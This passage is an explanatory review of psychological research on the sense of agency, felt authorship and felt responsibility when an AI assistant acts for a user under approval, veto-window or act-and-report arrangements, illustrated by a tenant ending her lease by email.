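# Felt authorship and responsibility when AI acts for a user who can override it

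## What does it mean to feel like the author of an action a machine carried out?

AI assistants send messages, change files, book appointments and buy things for their users, and many let the user refuse, stop or reverse what they do. The user may or may not feel that she did these things herself, and may or may not feel responsible for them. Psychologists have long studied a similar feeling called the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing an event through one's own action, such as turning on a light by flipping a switch. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews what happens to the sense of agency when people work with autopilots, driving aids and AI.

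The sense of agency requires an action of one's own, and a user whose assistant sends an email may not have performed one. Felt authorship is broader. It is a person's sense that an action or product is her own doing, whoever or whatever carried it out. A manager, for example, will usually call a letter hers even if her secretary typed and posted it. Felt responsibility is a person's sense that she has to answer for an outcome, and she can feel it about things she didn't do.

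### One email, five arrangements

Suppose a tenant can end the lease on her flat by emailing her landlord. She has accepted a job in another city, and her AI assistant has access to her email and calendar. The email is public in a small way, since the landlord reads it and makes plans around it. It is also hard to undo, because once he has promised the flat to someone else, a second email apologizing will not get it back.

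The tenant can write and send the email herself. Or she can tell the assistant "tell my landlord I'm leaving at the end of March" and let it word and send the message. In the other three arrangements, she told the assistant some weeks earlier only to take care of the move, and the assistant works out that the lease has to end. Under approval, it shows her a finished draft and sends it only after she says yes. Under a veto window, it tells her it will send the email at six o'clock, and does so unless she stops it. Under act and report, it sends the email and tells her afterwards.

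Software companies already sell versions of this. Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation*, a help page for a to-do list program, describes automations that pause before a high-impact step and ask the user, for example, whether to delete twelve completed tasks. Magical's *Human intervention and review* gives business customers a choice between an AI agent that waits for a human to approve its recommendation and one that acts at once and leaves a log for a human to review within a set time. Under Magical's test, the agent can act at once if catching a mistake within 24 hours would be fast enough. For the lease, 24 hours might well be too slow, because a landlord can find a new tenant in an afternoon.

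Engineers ranked such arrangements long before AI assistants existed. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a ten-level scale of automation in 2000, which Gawron (2019) reprints in *Automation in Aviation*. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The assistant's three ways of acting on its own plan are adjacent levels in the middle of the scale.

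| Arrangement | What the tenant does before the email goes out | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and sends it | Everything | 1 |
| Instruction | Decides, and tells the assistant | 1 for the decision; the assistant does the rest |
| Approval | Says yes to a draft | 5 |
| Veto window | Nothing, unless she wants to stop it | 6 |
| Act and report | Nothing | 7 |

Giving an instruction fits poorly on the ten-level scale because the levels grade only the choice of an action. Parasuraman and his co-authors treated that choice as one of four functions a machine can take over, alongside gathering information, analysing it and carrying out the action. A tenant who gives the instruction still decides what to do, but the machine does it and chooses the words.

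The levels also look more evenly spaced than they are. If the tenant does nothing, the email stays unsent at level 5, which requires her approval, but goes out at level 6, which only gives her time to veto it. If she spends the afternoon in a meeting with her phone off, she still has a lease that evening at level 5 but has lost it at level 6. Level 7 takes away her chance to stop the email beforehand, which she couldn't have used anyway with her phone off. An older scale by Endsley and Kiris, which Gawron also describes, has only five levels, and it also separates systems that need the human's agreement from systems that the human can only veto.

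### Causing it, controlling it, answering for it

When the tenant writes and sends the email herself, six things normally go together: she causes the action, she controls it, she feels that it is her own doing, she feels that she has to answer for it, other people hold her to it, and she is in fact responsible for it. When an assistant acts for her, some of these can be true without the others.

A person can help cause an action without controlling it. The tenant's job offer falls through, but its entry stays in her calendar, and the assistant, working under act and report, sends an email ending her lease. Her calendar and her old instruction to take care of the move helped cause the email, but she had no control over it because she learned of it only after it was sent.

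She can also have control over an action without feeling like its author. Under the veto window, she reads the announcement at four, knows she has two hours to stop the email with one tap, and goes back to work. After the email goes out, she may still think of sending it as something the assistant did.

Feeling like the author of an action is different from feeling responsible for it, even when a person does all the typing herself. Suppose a tenant writes an email ending her lease because her flatmate, who is also on the lease, asked her to and promised to deal with the consequences. She has no doubt that she wrote the email, but she thinks the flatmate must answer for it. Conversely, if a lodger loses his room because of an email the tenant never saw, she might feel that she owes him an explanation for something she doesn't regard as her doing.

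The tenant's sense of authorship may not match other people's view of who is responsible. The landlord holds her to a message sent from her address, perhaps without knowing that she has an assistant, while she thinks a program made a mistake. Or the lodger blames the company that makes the assistant, while the tenant feels responsible herself.

Finally, people can blame the wrong person. A stranger breaks into the tenant's account and tells the assistant to end the lease. The landlord blames the tenant, but he is wrong to blame her if she took reasonable care of her password.

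"Responsibility" covers at least three things that need separate names. Felt responsibility is the tenant's own sense of having to answer for the lost flat. Attributed responsibility is what the landlord, the lodger or a court assigns to her. Actual responsibility is whether she is answerable, which depends on things like what she knew and what she could have prevented. Writers on automation often tie these closely to the sense of agency. Pagliari and colleagues, for instance, call a reliable sense of agency essential for attributing causal, moral and legal responsibility. That may be true of how people assign responsibility to themselves, but not of the landlord, who assigns it to the tenant without access to what she experienced.

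### Feeling and judgement

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, distinguish two levels of the sense of agency. In the feeling of agency, a person registers automatically, without concepts or reflection, whether they are the agent. The judgement of agency is a belief about who started the action, based partly on that feeling and partly on context, prior beliefs and social norms.

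When the tenant presses send, the feeling of authorship attaches to pressing the key and seeing the message leave the screen. When the lodger asks her a week later whether she ended the lease, her answer is a judgement. Researchers measure judgements by asking people, but they usually infer the feeling from indirect signs such as intentional binding, the tendency to perceive the time between one's action and its effect as shorter than it was. Under act and report, the tenant makes no movement that the feeling could attach to. She can still judge that she ended the lease, and she might naturally say, "I ended my lease in March."

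Bayne and Pacherie (2007), in *Narrators and comparators*, make a similar distinction. They hold that low-level mechanisms in the system that produces action explain the experience of agency, and that the story a person tells about herself helps to explain her judgements of agency. On that view, two tenants with the same assistant and the same email could judge differently. One could count what the assistant does as her own action because she sees herself as running her life through a good assistant, while the other could disagree because she sees herself as someone who deals with her own landlord.

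Pagliari and colleagues use a different division, into the senses of intending, initiating and controlling an action. They argue that when a system makes the decisions, people mostly credit it with initiating the action and, to a lesser degree, with intending it. The user is left with a sense of control, which they warn can be illusory. A "stop" button that reaches the assistant a second too late would make the tenant feel in control of the email without letting them stop it.

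### Comparing prediction with result

The comparator model began as a theory of how the brain controls movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy, called the efference copy, and uses it to predict what the movement will look and feel like. It then compares this prediction with what the senses report. If the two match, the brain registers the event as self-caused, and if they don't, it registers the event as caused from outside. Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014) explain in *From action intentions to action effects* that, under this model, the sense of agency should get stronger as the match gets closer and can arise only after the result has come in.

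Applied strictly, the comparator model covers the movement of the tenant's finger and perhaps the word "sent" on her screen. Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, distinguish agency over one's movements from agency over events in the environment, and argue that the model comes from studies of sensations closely tied to movement. The end of a lease is much less closely tied to the tenant's movement than those sensations are. They also think a simpler model, based on the motor signal alone, explains agency over movements just as well.

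A looser version compares what the tenant intended with what happened, and it does make predictions about the lease case. If she writes and sends the email herself, the two match closely. They also match closely if she reads the assistant's draft before approving it, because she knows word for word what her click will send. If she instructs the assistant to write and send the email, the match depends on what it sends. If she wanted a friendly note and it sent two stiff lines, the email should feel less like hers.

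Under a veto window, the tenant knows what will happen at six, but not from anything she is doing, so she lacks the action-based prediction that the model requires. Similarly, a passenger who has read the timetable expects the train to leave but does not feel that she is driving it. The tenant's prediction matches the result only if she presses "stop" and sees the email held back, and she should then feel agency over the stopping. Under act and report, she has no prediction of any kind to compare with the result.

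### Priority, consistency and exclusivity

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley treat the experience of will as an inference. People feel that they willed an act when they interpret their own thought as its cause, whether or not it was. In one of their examples, someone looks at a tree branch on a windless day, thinks it is about to move, and then sees it move. If that happens again, she will begin to feel that she is moving it.

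They name three conditions. Priority means that the thought comes shortly before the act. They suggest a limit of about three seconds, roughly the time it takes the mind to wander from one thing to another, or about 30 seconds, the time people can hold something in memory without rehearsing it. A plan from last week adds little to the feeling of authorship unless it comes back to mind just as the act happens. Consistency means that the thought fits the act. Exclusivity means that no other cause, such as another person, is apparent.

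An assistant that writes and sends emails is a very visible rival cause, so exclusivity should be weaker in every arrangement except writing and sending the email oneself. How much weaker depends on the order of events. Wegner and Wheatley point to a general tendency to give earlier causes in a chain more credit than later ones. Under instruction, the chain starts with the tenant's own thought, and if the assistant acts within seconds, priority is strong too. Under approval, the chain starts when the assistant proposes ending the lease, and the tenant then thinks about ending it and clicks to approve. In Wegner and Wheatley's account of hypnosis, the hypnotist likewise suggests each act, the person thinks of it and does it, and after enough repetitions the person's own thoughts seem only to echo the suggestions. A tenant who approves thirty of the assistant's proposals a day is in a similar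 position, though unlike the hypnotised person, she can read each one and refuse.

The veto window mostly fails to meet the priority condition, because the tenant thought about the email at four but was thinking of something else when it was sent at six. A ten-second countdown should therefore leave her with more sense of authorship than a two-hour window, even though it gives her far less time to object, because it keeps the email in her mind until it is sent. If she does stop the email, Wegner and Wheatley would expect her to feel a marked sense of will, since they think people can feel it most strongly when a thought of stopping seems to have overcome an impulse. But the impulse they describe is the person's own, whereas the tenant overcomes the assistant's plan.

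Act and report should produce the weakest feeling of authorship, because the user's thought comes after the act. But Wegner and Wheatley allow for exceptions. People sometimes claim they intended an act even though they could only have known what they were doing afterwards, and in those cases consistency or exclusivity has to make up for the missing priority. The tenant may read the report, find that it is just what she would have done, and feel that the email is her own. The theory can explain her reaction either way, which makes it more believable but also harder to refute.

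### Ease of choosing

In both theories so far, a sense of agency can form only after the act, and usually only after its result. Chambon and colleagues argue that part of it forms earlier, while a person is selecting what to do. She feels more in control of what follows when one action comes to mind without competition than when several compete, even if the result is equally predictable. She experiences this ease or conflict only as a vague impression that things are going right or wrong. Sidarus, Vuorre and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency*, point out that a person has to select an action before carrying it out, so any contribution from selection must come before the act.

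In ordinary life, the ease of choosing an action is a decent guide to control, because people who know at once what to do tend to get what they want. But ease does not measure any real connection between the action and its result, so Chambon and colleagues call the sense of control it gives an illusion.

In the lease example, this account predicts that felt control will vary more within an arrangement than between arrangements. A tenant who writes the email herself after three nights of going back and forth should feel less in control of it than one who was sure from the start. With instruction, she faces the same hard choice about leaving but doesn't have to choose the words. With approval, she only has to say yes or no, and saying yes is easy if the draft looks fine. With a veto window, it is unclear whether letting the email go out counts as selecting an action. With act and report, she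 has nothing to select until the email has been sent, when she can choose whether to try to take it back.

All of this applies the theory well beyond the choices it deals with, such as which of two keys to press. Deciding where to live may not work the same way.

### Where the accounts disagree

On the looser version of the comparator model, a tenant who has read and approved a draft should feel more like the author of the action than one who only gave an instruction, because the first tenant knows exactly what the action will bring about. Wegner's conditions imply the opposite, because the tenant who gave the instruction had the thought first. Ease of choosing doesn't distinguish the two cases, since either decision can be easy or hard.

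These accounts also disagree about careful reading. Suppose one tenant studies the draft, hesitates over the date and then says yes, while another says yes in half a second. The careful reader should have the stronger sense of agency under the comparator model, because only she had a definite prediction. The fast one should have it if agency depends on ease of choosing. In that case, an approval step that makes people stop and think could give them more control over the email but make them feel less in control of it. Wegner's conditions probably favour the careful reader, who has had time to form a thought that fits the email, although she has also had longer to notice the assistant's part in it.

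Some of this conflict arises because the theories explain different levels. Synofzik and colleagues argue that the comparator model may explain the feeling of agency but cannot explain the judgement, because judging also depends on context and background beliefs. They think it is inadequate even for the feeling, since people can have a sense of agency over movements they never commanded. In their view, Wegner's account suits judgements but not the feeling, because an inference made after the event would be too slow and unreliable for a nervous system that must constantly distinguish its own effects from outside ones. *Commentary on Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen* (2009) replies to an earlier version of their criticism of the comparator model and reinterprets some of the evidence against the model as evidence for it.

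Synofzik and colleagues would combine the theories. They propose that the brain weighs cues to authorship by how reliable each is at the moment, and that what happens after the act counts for more when the internal cues are weak. Chambon and colleagues doubt that reliability alone sets the weights. A tenant who presses send has strong internal cues. She has almost none if she lets a veto window run out, or under act and report, so her judgement should depend more on what she believes about the assistant and on how things turn out. Wegner and Wheatley note that people usually imagine success when they act, so a success fits the earlier thought better than a failure does. The same email might then feel like her own doing if the landlord thanks her for the early notice, and like the assistant's if he keeps the deposit.

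Chambon and colleagues also lean towards the idea that people assume by default that they are the agent of an action, and give up that assumption only when there is enough evidence against it. A tenant might therefore still feel that she sent an email if her assistant sent it after a veto window she half remembers agreeing to. She is less likely to feel this under act and report, where the assistant tells her that it sent the email.

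## How are felt authorship and felt responsibility measured?

The feeling of agency is hard to ask about because people hardly notice it while they act, so researchers usually rely on intentional binding instead. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* contrasts this feeling with vision, where experience is strong and stable.

### Timing an action and its effect

In the simplest version, a person presses a button, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the gap. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, did this in virtual reality. Participants first practised on pairs of tones and were told after each try how far off they were. They then pressed a red buzzer, heard a tone 200, 400 or 800 milliseconds (ms) later and typed their estimate on a virtual keypad. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing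 a Computer to Act*, had participants choose their estimate from a list running from 50 to 1000 ms. Le, Burke and Bayliss, in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, had participants hold down the space bar for as long as they thought the gap had lasted.

Suppose the real gap is 500 ms and a participant judges it to be 450 ms. Her error is 450 − 500 = −50 ms. This error alone doesn't show binding, because she may underestimate all gaps of that length. The researcher therefore needs a control condition, in which the participant judges the same gap without having acted. If she says 480 ms there, her control error is −20 ms, and acting has shortened her estimate by a further 30 ms. If she says 430 ms there, the gap seemed longer when she acted, so there is no binding.

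Errors in judging the gap can be large for reasons unrelated to acting. The three gaps in Wiesing and Zimmermann's first experiment average 467 ms. Participants estimated them at 271 ms on average when they pressed the buzzer and 308 ms when it went down by itself, so pressing accounts for 37 ms of the 196 ms underestimate. An estimate can also be nearly right and still show binding. In Le and colleagues' first experiment, people who acted alone judged the gap at 98 per cent of its real length, but they judged it at 110 per cent when they merely watched.

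The older method uses a Libet clock, a dial with a rotating pointer. The person reports where the pointer stood when she pressed a key or heard a tone. *The readiness potential reflects intentional binding* describes four conditions: she times a key press alone, a tone alone, a key press that produces a tone 250 ms later, and a tone that her key press produced. If she places the press 10 ms too early when it stands alone and 10 ms too late when a tone follows, her action binding is 20 ms. If she places the tone 5 ms too late when it stands alone and 35 ms too early when she caused it, her outcome binding is 40 ms. Together, these shifts bring her reported times for the press and the tone 60 ms closer than when she times each alone.

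Unlike interval estimation, the clock shows which of the two events has shifted. But it takes longer, and people have to watch it, so Didion and colleagues didn't use it for a task with moving objects on the screen. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* suggests that the clock may also be more reliable. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a 2022 finding that people's binding scores on the two methods are uncorrelated, which is a problem if both are supposed to measure the same feeling.

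### Does binding require an intention?

In 2002, Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras found that a button press and a tone seemed closer together in time when people pressed voluntarily than when, for example, the experimenter moved their finger. They took this as a mark of intention, hence the name "intentional binding", according to *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a NeuroBanter blog post by one of the researchers in this dispute.

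Buehner argued in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012) that causation is enough to make two events seem closer together in time. His participants pressed a key when they expected a light to flash. Sometimes a signal light came before the flash, and sometimes the participant or a machine triggered the flash by pressing a button. In the first experiment, participants expected the flash 27 ms too early after their own press, 36 ms too early after the machine's, and 6 ms too late after the signal light. His explanation is that causes and effects usually occur close together and people's sense of time is imprecise, so people perceive two events as closer together when they think one caused the other.

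In *Intentional binding without intentional action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) used a virtual hand to test whether binding requires intentional action. Participants pressed a virtual button themselves, kept still and watched the hand press it, or saw the button go down with no hand there. They felt a tap on the finger when the hand pressed, whether or not they had moved. Binding was equally strong whether participants pressed the button or only watched the hand press it, and weaker without a hand. In a follow-up, people reported more agency when they had pressed the button themselves. The sense of agency therefore changed while binding stayed the same, which is hard to reconcile with using binding to measure it.

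Wiesing and Zimmermann repeated the experiment three times, with 26 people each time, and got a different result. Gaps seemed shorter after a real press than after a fake one, by 64, 36 and 32 ms. They had suspected that the original result came from people's tendency to pull estimates towards the average gap, but their attempt to reduce that tendency failed and the difference appeared anyway. They now suspect that the original study's less precise hand tracking explains its result. They conclude that intention, rather than causation, produces binding, which goes further than their data. A button press caused the tone in all three of their conditions, so they couldn't measure how much causation contributes.

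The usual reply to the critics, which Le and colleagues adopt while granting that the dispute is open, is that a well-matched control can isolate the part of binding due to intentional action. The 500 ms example can show how, on the assumption that the parts simply add up:

| What comes before the tone | Judged gap | What has shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated flash of light | 490 ms | General timing error (10 ms) |
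| A machine presses the button | 470 ms | The same, plus a belief that the press caused the tone (20 ms) |
| She presses the button | 450 ms | Both of these, plus her own pressing (20 ms) |

A researcher who used only the flash as a control would attribute 40 ms to the participant's action, twice the correct 20 ms obtained by using the machine's press as the control.

A well-matched comparison is hard to build. *Interplay of Agency and Ownership*, which used an artificial hand, compared the gap between a press and a sound with the gap between two sounds, and warns that the strong binding it found could come from the difference in sensations. Suzuki's fake hand was a much closer match, but NeuroBanter notes that it still left out the feeling of the arm moving. The extra binding that Wiesing and Zimmermann found could therefore come from that feeling instead of from the intention. *Intentional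 Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* raises another possibility, that people bind the tone to their action because acting lets them control when the tone comes.

Haering and Kiesel (2012), in *Mine is Earlier than Yours*, cite earlier work in which binding was stronger when people believed that they, rather than someone else, had caused the effect. But *The developmental profile of temporal binding* treats causation as necessary and sufficient for binding, and describes the evidence that intention adds anything in adults as mixed. A matched control can therefore show that acting changed how someone perceived time, but calling that change a feeling of agency requires a further assumption.

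### Asking people directly

Researchers who ask people directly usually ask about control or causation. Le and colleagues asked how much control people felt over the outcome, on a slider from "No Control" to "Full Control". Didion and colleagues asked "To which extent do you feel like you caused the character to move", with answers from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"), but described the answers as ratings of control. Treating causation as control may matter little when a key press moves a character, but it would matter in the lease example, where the tenant with the outdated calendar entry helped cause the email but didn't control it.

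The timing of the question matters too. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 papers on agency in people who use technology to extend their abilities. They point out that questionnaires usually come after the task and can miss changes during it. Didion and colleagues asked for one rating after every 18 rounds. Similarly, a tenant who rates her assistant once a week would have to give a single answer covering both the email she studied and the ten she approved without studying.

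People may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* mentions this risk and adds that asking about agency might change the experience itself. For example, someone who sends an email without thinking about it may start to wonder whose it was only when a question appears on the screen.

When an AI assistant is involved, the questions have to cover two contributors. A single scale from "entirely the assistant" to "entirely me" forces people to divide credit as a fixed sum, though they may not think of it that way. Two separate ratings, one for "my contribution" and one for "the AI's contribution", allow both to be high or both to be low. In the following made-up example, each rating runs from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the tenant's share of the total, which is roughly what she would have to mark on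 the single scale.

| How the email came about | My contribution | The AI's contribution | My share |
|---|---|---|---|
| She dictates it and the assistant tidies the spelling | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| She says what to tell the landlord and the assistant writes a page | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Her flatmate writes it, the assistant forwards it and she taps yes | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Between the first email and the second, her share falls from 75 to 50 per cent, although she thinks she contributed just as much. A researcher using only the single scale might wrongly report that the assistant had weakened her sense of authorship. The second and third emails get the same mark, although she feels much more involved in one than the other. A scale like Didion and colleagues', which measures only the user's part, avoids the first mistake but doesn't measure how much credit the user gives the machine.

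Even with separate ratings, an item about "my contribution" needs to specify what the contribution is to, because the tenant may think that the decision to leave was all hers but hardly any of the wording was. Contribution is also not quite the same as authorship. She could rate her contribution to the third email at 20 and still call it her email, because it went out in her name with her consent.

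### Control and responsibility

Feeling in control of an action or feeling that one caused it is not the same as feeling responsible for it, yet researchers often draw conclusions about responsibility from questions about control or causation. Le and colleagues asked only about control, but they interpreted lower ratings as a sign that people feel less responsible when a partner could also act. Didion and colleagues asked about causing a movement, and used their results to give advice on how to make people take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions.

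Someone who gave away her control over an event can still feel responsible for it. Suppose the tenant switches off her phone before a veto window closes, so she can't stop the email at six o'clock. If a researcher asks how much control she had over the email, she may well answer "none" and still feel responsible for it, because she knew the window was open. Someone else, whose assistant never told him about the window, might also answer "none" but feel no responsibility.

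A question that uses the word "responsible" may still not measure felt responsibility, because the word also has a purely causal sense, as when a storm is responsible for a broken fence. A participant who says that she was responsible for a tone probably means that her key press produced it, since nobody has to answer for a tone. A measure of felt responsibility needs an outcome that matters to someone and a question that makes the intended sense clear. A better question would be: "If your landlord complained about this email, how far would you feel that you owed him an explanation?" Researchers could ask separately whether the participant would feel obliged to put things right, because people can feel that obligation without feeling to blame.

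Temporal binding is even less closely tied to responsibility than to felt authorship. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* calls the relevance of such indirect measures to social ideas of responsibility "less clear", because they agree poorly with ratings and with one another.

### When binding and ratings disagree

Measures of felt authorship often disagree. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014) compared binding with ratings and with sensory attenuation, the tendency to perceive the effects of one's own actions as weaker. Binding and attenuation did not correlate with each other or with the ratings. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, a virtual-reality study of about thirty people, stronger binding went with higher ratings in only one of six comparisons, the one where people made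 the movement themselves and the effect followed after 200 ms.

Finding no correlation between two measures is weak evidence that they measure different things, because noisy measures correlate poorly even when the things they measure are closely related. The expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation were 0.6, and the reliabilities were 0.4 for binding and 0.8 for the rating, the expected correlation would be 0.6 × √0.32, or about 0.34, which a study of thirty people could easily fail to detect.

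A change in the experiment that pushes the two measures in different directions is more telling, as when Le and colleagues gave people a virtual partner and found stronger binding but lower control ratings. In *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019) varied how consistently people's actions had produced their effects in an earlier phase. When they removed the short break before the main phase, the influence of that earlier experience reversed for ratings but not for binding. Noise alone is unlikely to produce this difference. Ma and colleagues conclude that the two measures draw on different information.

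One interpretation, which Didion and colleagues give for their results, is that binding reflects the feeling of agency, ratings reflect the judgement of agency, and the two can differ. When people could choose left or right, they mostly said that they had caused a game character's movement, but their estimates of the gap before the movement showed no binding. However, that gap began when the computer spoke the command, not when the participant pressed the key, and nobody estimated the time between the key press and the movement. The study also tested corrected timing errors against zero and had no passive control, so it can't show how long the gap would have seemed to someone who only watched.

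The other interpretation is that binding measures something else, such as perceived causation, so there is no conflict between feeling and judgement to explain. The disagreement between the measures doesn't show which interpretation is right, but it does mean that neither measure can stand in for the other. Strong binding doesn't show that the tenant really felt in control of an email when she says she had little control over it. Nor is weak binding evidence that she is wrong about her own experience if she says that she sent it. Her answer is still the best evidence of her judgement, provided the question was clear.

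Binding can't be measured for much of what an assistant does. The experiments use gaps of about a second or less between an action and its result, and the length of the gap can itself affect the measurement. *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences* found binding only at gaps of 500 ms or more, although other studies usually find that it weakens as the gap grows. A researcher could time the gap between the tenant's tap on "approve" and the appearance of the word "sent". But when an email goes out at six because she did nothing at four, there is no action to time, so the researcher has to ask her instead.

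## What happens to felt authorship as the machine does more of the work?

In an experiment with an autopilot, people felt less like the author of an action the more of it the machine did, as one would expect. In an experiment with a joystick, however, people's sense of control held up, and at one point rose, until the machine was doing nearly everything.

### An autopilot with four settings

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, ran the autopilot experiment with thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory who had no particular flying skill. Participants watched an aircraft follow its path on a screen until another aircraft got in the way, which the computer marked with a red circle. Avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, dialing it in with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to apply it. The computer took over these steps one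 by one. The word "resolved" or "not resolved" appeared 750, 1500 or 2250 ms after the button press.

| Who chooses the heading | Who dials it in | Who presses the button | Closest case with the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | Participant | She writes and sends the email |
| Computer | Participant | Participant | The assistant advises her to end the lease, and she writes and sends the email |
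| Computer | Computer | Participant | Approval |
| Computer | Computer | Computer | Act and report, except that the participant watched it happen |

After every try, participants estimated the gap between the button press and the message. After each block of nine tries, they rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. At each step down the table, the gap seemed longer, which means that binding weakened, and the ratings fell.

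In the first three settings, participants pressed the same button and judged the same gap, so the difference in their estimates must come from what happened before the press, not from the finger movement. This is hard to reconcile with a strict comparator model, but it fits the view of Chambon and his colleagues that part of the sense of agency forms while a person selects what to do. If this carries over to email, a tenant who presses "send" on a draft that the assistant thought of and wrote will feel less agency than one who presses it on a draft of her own.

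The fourth setting is harder to compare with the others because nobody pressed anything, so participants judged the gap between a green light and the message. Estimates also did not differ reliably between settings when the gap was 750 ms, although that is long for a binding experiment. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that varies from task to task, but they had no independent way to check this.

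They also found that each person's estimates and ratings were strongly related, with an average correlation of −0.84, and took this as support for using binding to measure agency. But each correlation was calculated from only four points, one for each setting. Anything else that changed steadily with automation, such as how busy the participant was, would have correlated with the ratings about as well.

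Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, warn that people who notice several conditions in an experiment tend to rate each one differently, even if their sense of agency is the same in all of them. The autopilot participants went through four obviously different blocks and rated each one once. This habit could explain some of the stepwise pattern in their ratings, though probably not all of it, since doing the whole task really is different from doing none of it.

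### A joystick that helps

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, asked people to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar with a joystick. The computer secretly reduced their error by a fixed percentage, so a cursor that the joystick alone would have put 100 pixels from the centre appeared 67 pixels away at 33 per cent automation and 10 pixels away at 90 per cent. At 100 per cent the cursor sat exactly on the centre, whatever the participant did. In some rounds the computer increased the error instead, so that at −33 per cent the same cursor appeared 133 pixels away.

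Each of two experiments had thirty participants. After each round, which lasted about 17 seconds, they rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had had over the cursor and how well they had done. They felt more in control at 33 per cent automation than with none. Their control ratings at 66, 80, 85 and 90 per cent did not differ reliably from those without automation, and were lower only at 95 and 100 per cent. Their ratings of their own performance kept rising up to 100 per cent. The lack of a reliable difference doesn't prove that people felt equally in control at 90 per cent, but any loss must have been modest compared with the drop at 95 and 100 per cent.

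Ueda and colleagues think that people keep their sense of agency if automation improves their performance and they keep operating the tool. The part about performance has good support. People felt more in control when the computer reduced the cursor's error by 66 per cent than when it increased the error by the same proportion. In an earlier experiment they describe, people used two keys to steer a dot to a goal, and the computer stopped the dot from moving away from the goal. People felt more in control with this help than when the dot followed every key press.

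The effect of continuous involvement is harder to assess, because everyone in the joystick experiment was continuously involved. The cursor disappeared if they stopped moving the joystick for more than a second, so no condition let them just watch. The autopilot participants acted only briefly in each round, or not at all, and they lost their sense of agency sooner. But the two experiments differ in so many other ways that this comparison proves little. Berberian and colleagues also don't report whether participants avoided more conflicts as the computer took over, so it is unclear whether automation improved performance in their task.

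Good performance and continuous involvement together are not enough to preserve a sense of control. At 100 per cent automation, the cursor was always in the right place and people were still moving the joystick, but their movements no longer affected the cursor's position. They felt less in control than without any help. When Ueda and colleagues reanalysed their data, they found that control ratings were lower the further the visible cursor was from where the joystick would have put it. One would expect this from the comparator model, though the researchers could only guess what participants had predicted.

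Not knowing about the help can't fully explain why people felt in control. Ueda and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura in which people took credit for improved performance even when they knew about the assistance.

A more promising explanation is that the two machines took over different things. With the joystick, the participant was always trying to follow the bar, and the computer helped her do it. The autopilot first took over the choice of heading, so from then on the participant was carrying out or watching a plan that wasn't her own. Wen and colleagues argue that people can have a strong sense of agency when they reach an intended goal, even if the details of the movement don't match what they predicted. They suggest that for drivers of partly automated cars, what may matter is whether the car does what the driver intends. On this view, a machine can do a lot of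 the work without weakening a person's sense of agency, as long as it serves an intention she already has. This explanation is consistent with both results, but neither experiment tested it directly.

Suppose the tenant types her email and the assistant corrects her spelling and smooths her sentences as she goes. She is busy throughout, the email gets better, and it still says what she wanted to say. She may well feel as much its author as if she had typed every letter correctly. If the assistant goes on to replace whole paragraphs, she will at some point notice that the words on the screen aren't the ones she was typing. Nobody knows where that point lies. The 90 per cent figure is a share of the tracking error in one joystick task, so it can't be applied to her email. Ueda and colleagues expect the turning point to vary with the task. People steering a tanker, for example, which responds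 to its controls only after a long delay, might tolerate even more automation before they notice.

They also suggest that leaving operators a small contribution may be enough to preserve their sense of agency. But even if it is, those operators may not be any better at stepping in when something goes wrong. Wen and colleagues describe a study of automated driving in which people held the wheel and looked at the road when the car reminded them to, but still failed to prevent a crash.

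### Deciding when to press

Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, separated deciding from acting in a much simpler task. They recruited 180 people through a student mailing list. Some pressed a key whenever they liked, some pressed it after the computer alerted them, and for the rest the computer triggered the event. A tone followed 1.25 to 2.25 seconds later, and participants reproduced the gap by pressing the space bar twice.

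On average, people underestimated the gap by 29 ms when they decided for themselves when to press the key, overestimated it by 31 ms when the computer prompted them, and overestimated it by 84 ms when the computer acted. A little over half of the total change came between free and prompted presses, so being told to press weakened binding about as much as then not pressing at all, even though the only thing people had to decide was when to press.

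The data vary widely around these averages, with standard deviations of nearly 400 ms. The alert also adds an event to the sequence, which could by itself affect people's sense of time. Since the researchers didn't ask participants how much control they felt, their conclusions about agency depend entirely on the disputed link between binding and agency.

Participants also had to remember either two or eight letters while they did the task. The number of letters mattered only for those whom the computer had alerted, whose average error rose from 2 ms with two letters to 61 ms with eight. If that holds outside the laboratory, a tenant who taps "yes" to a draft email will feel less agency if she is thinking about a meeting, but distraction will matter less if she starts the email herself.

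Zanatto and colleagues recommend that a machine give its information or instructions about two seconds before the user has to step in. Their data don't support this, because they varied the time between the key press and the tone, not the time between the alert and the key press.

### Giving orders to another person

With the autopilot and the alerts, the machine decides and the person carries out some or all of the action. When a person gives an instruction, they decide and someone or something else acts.

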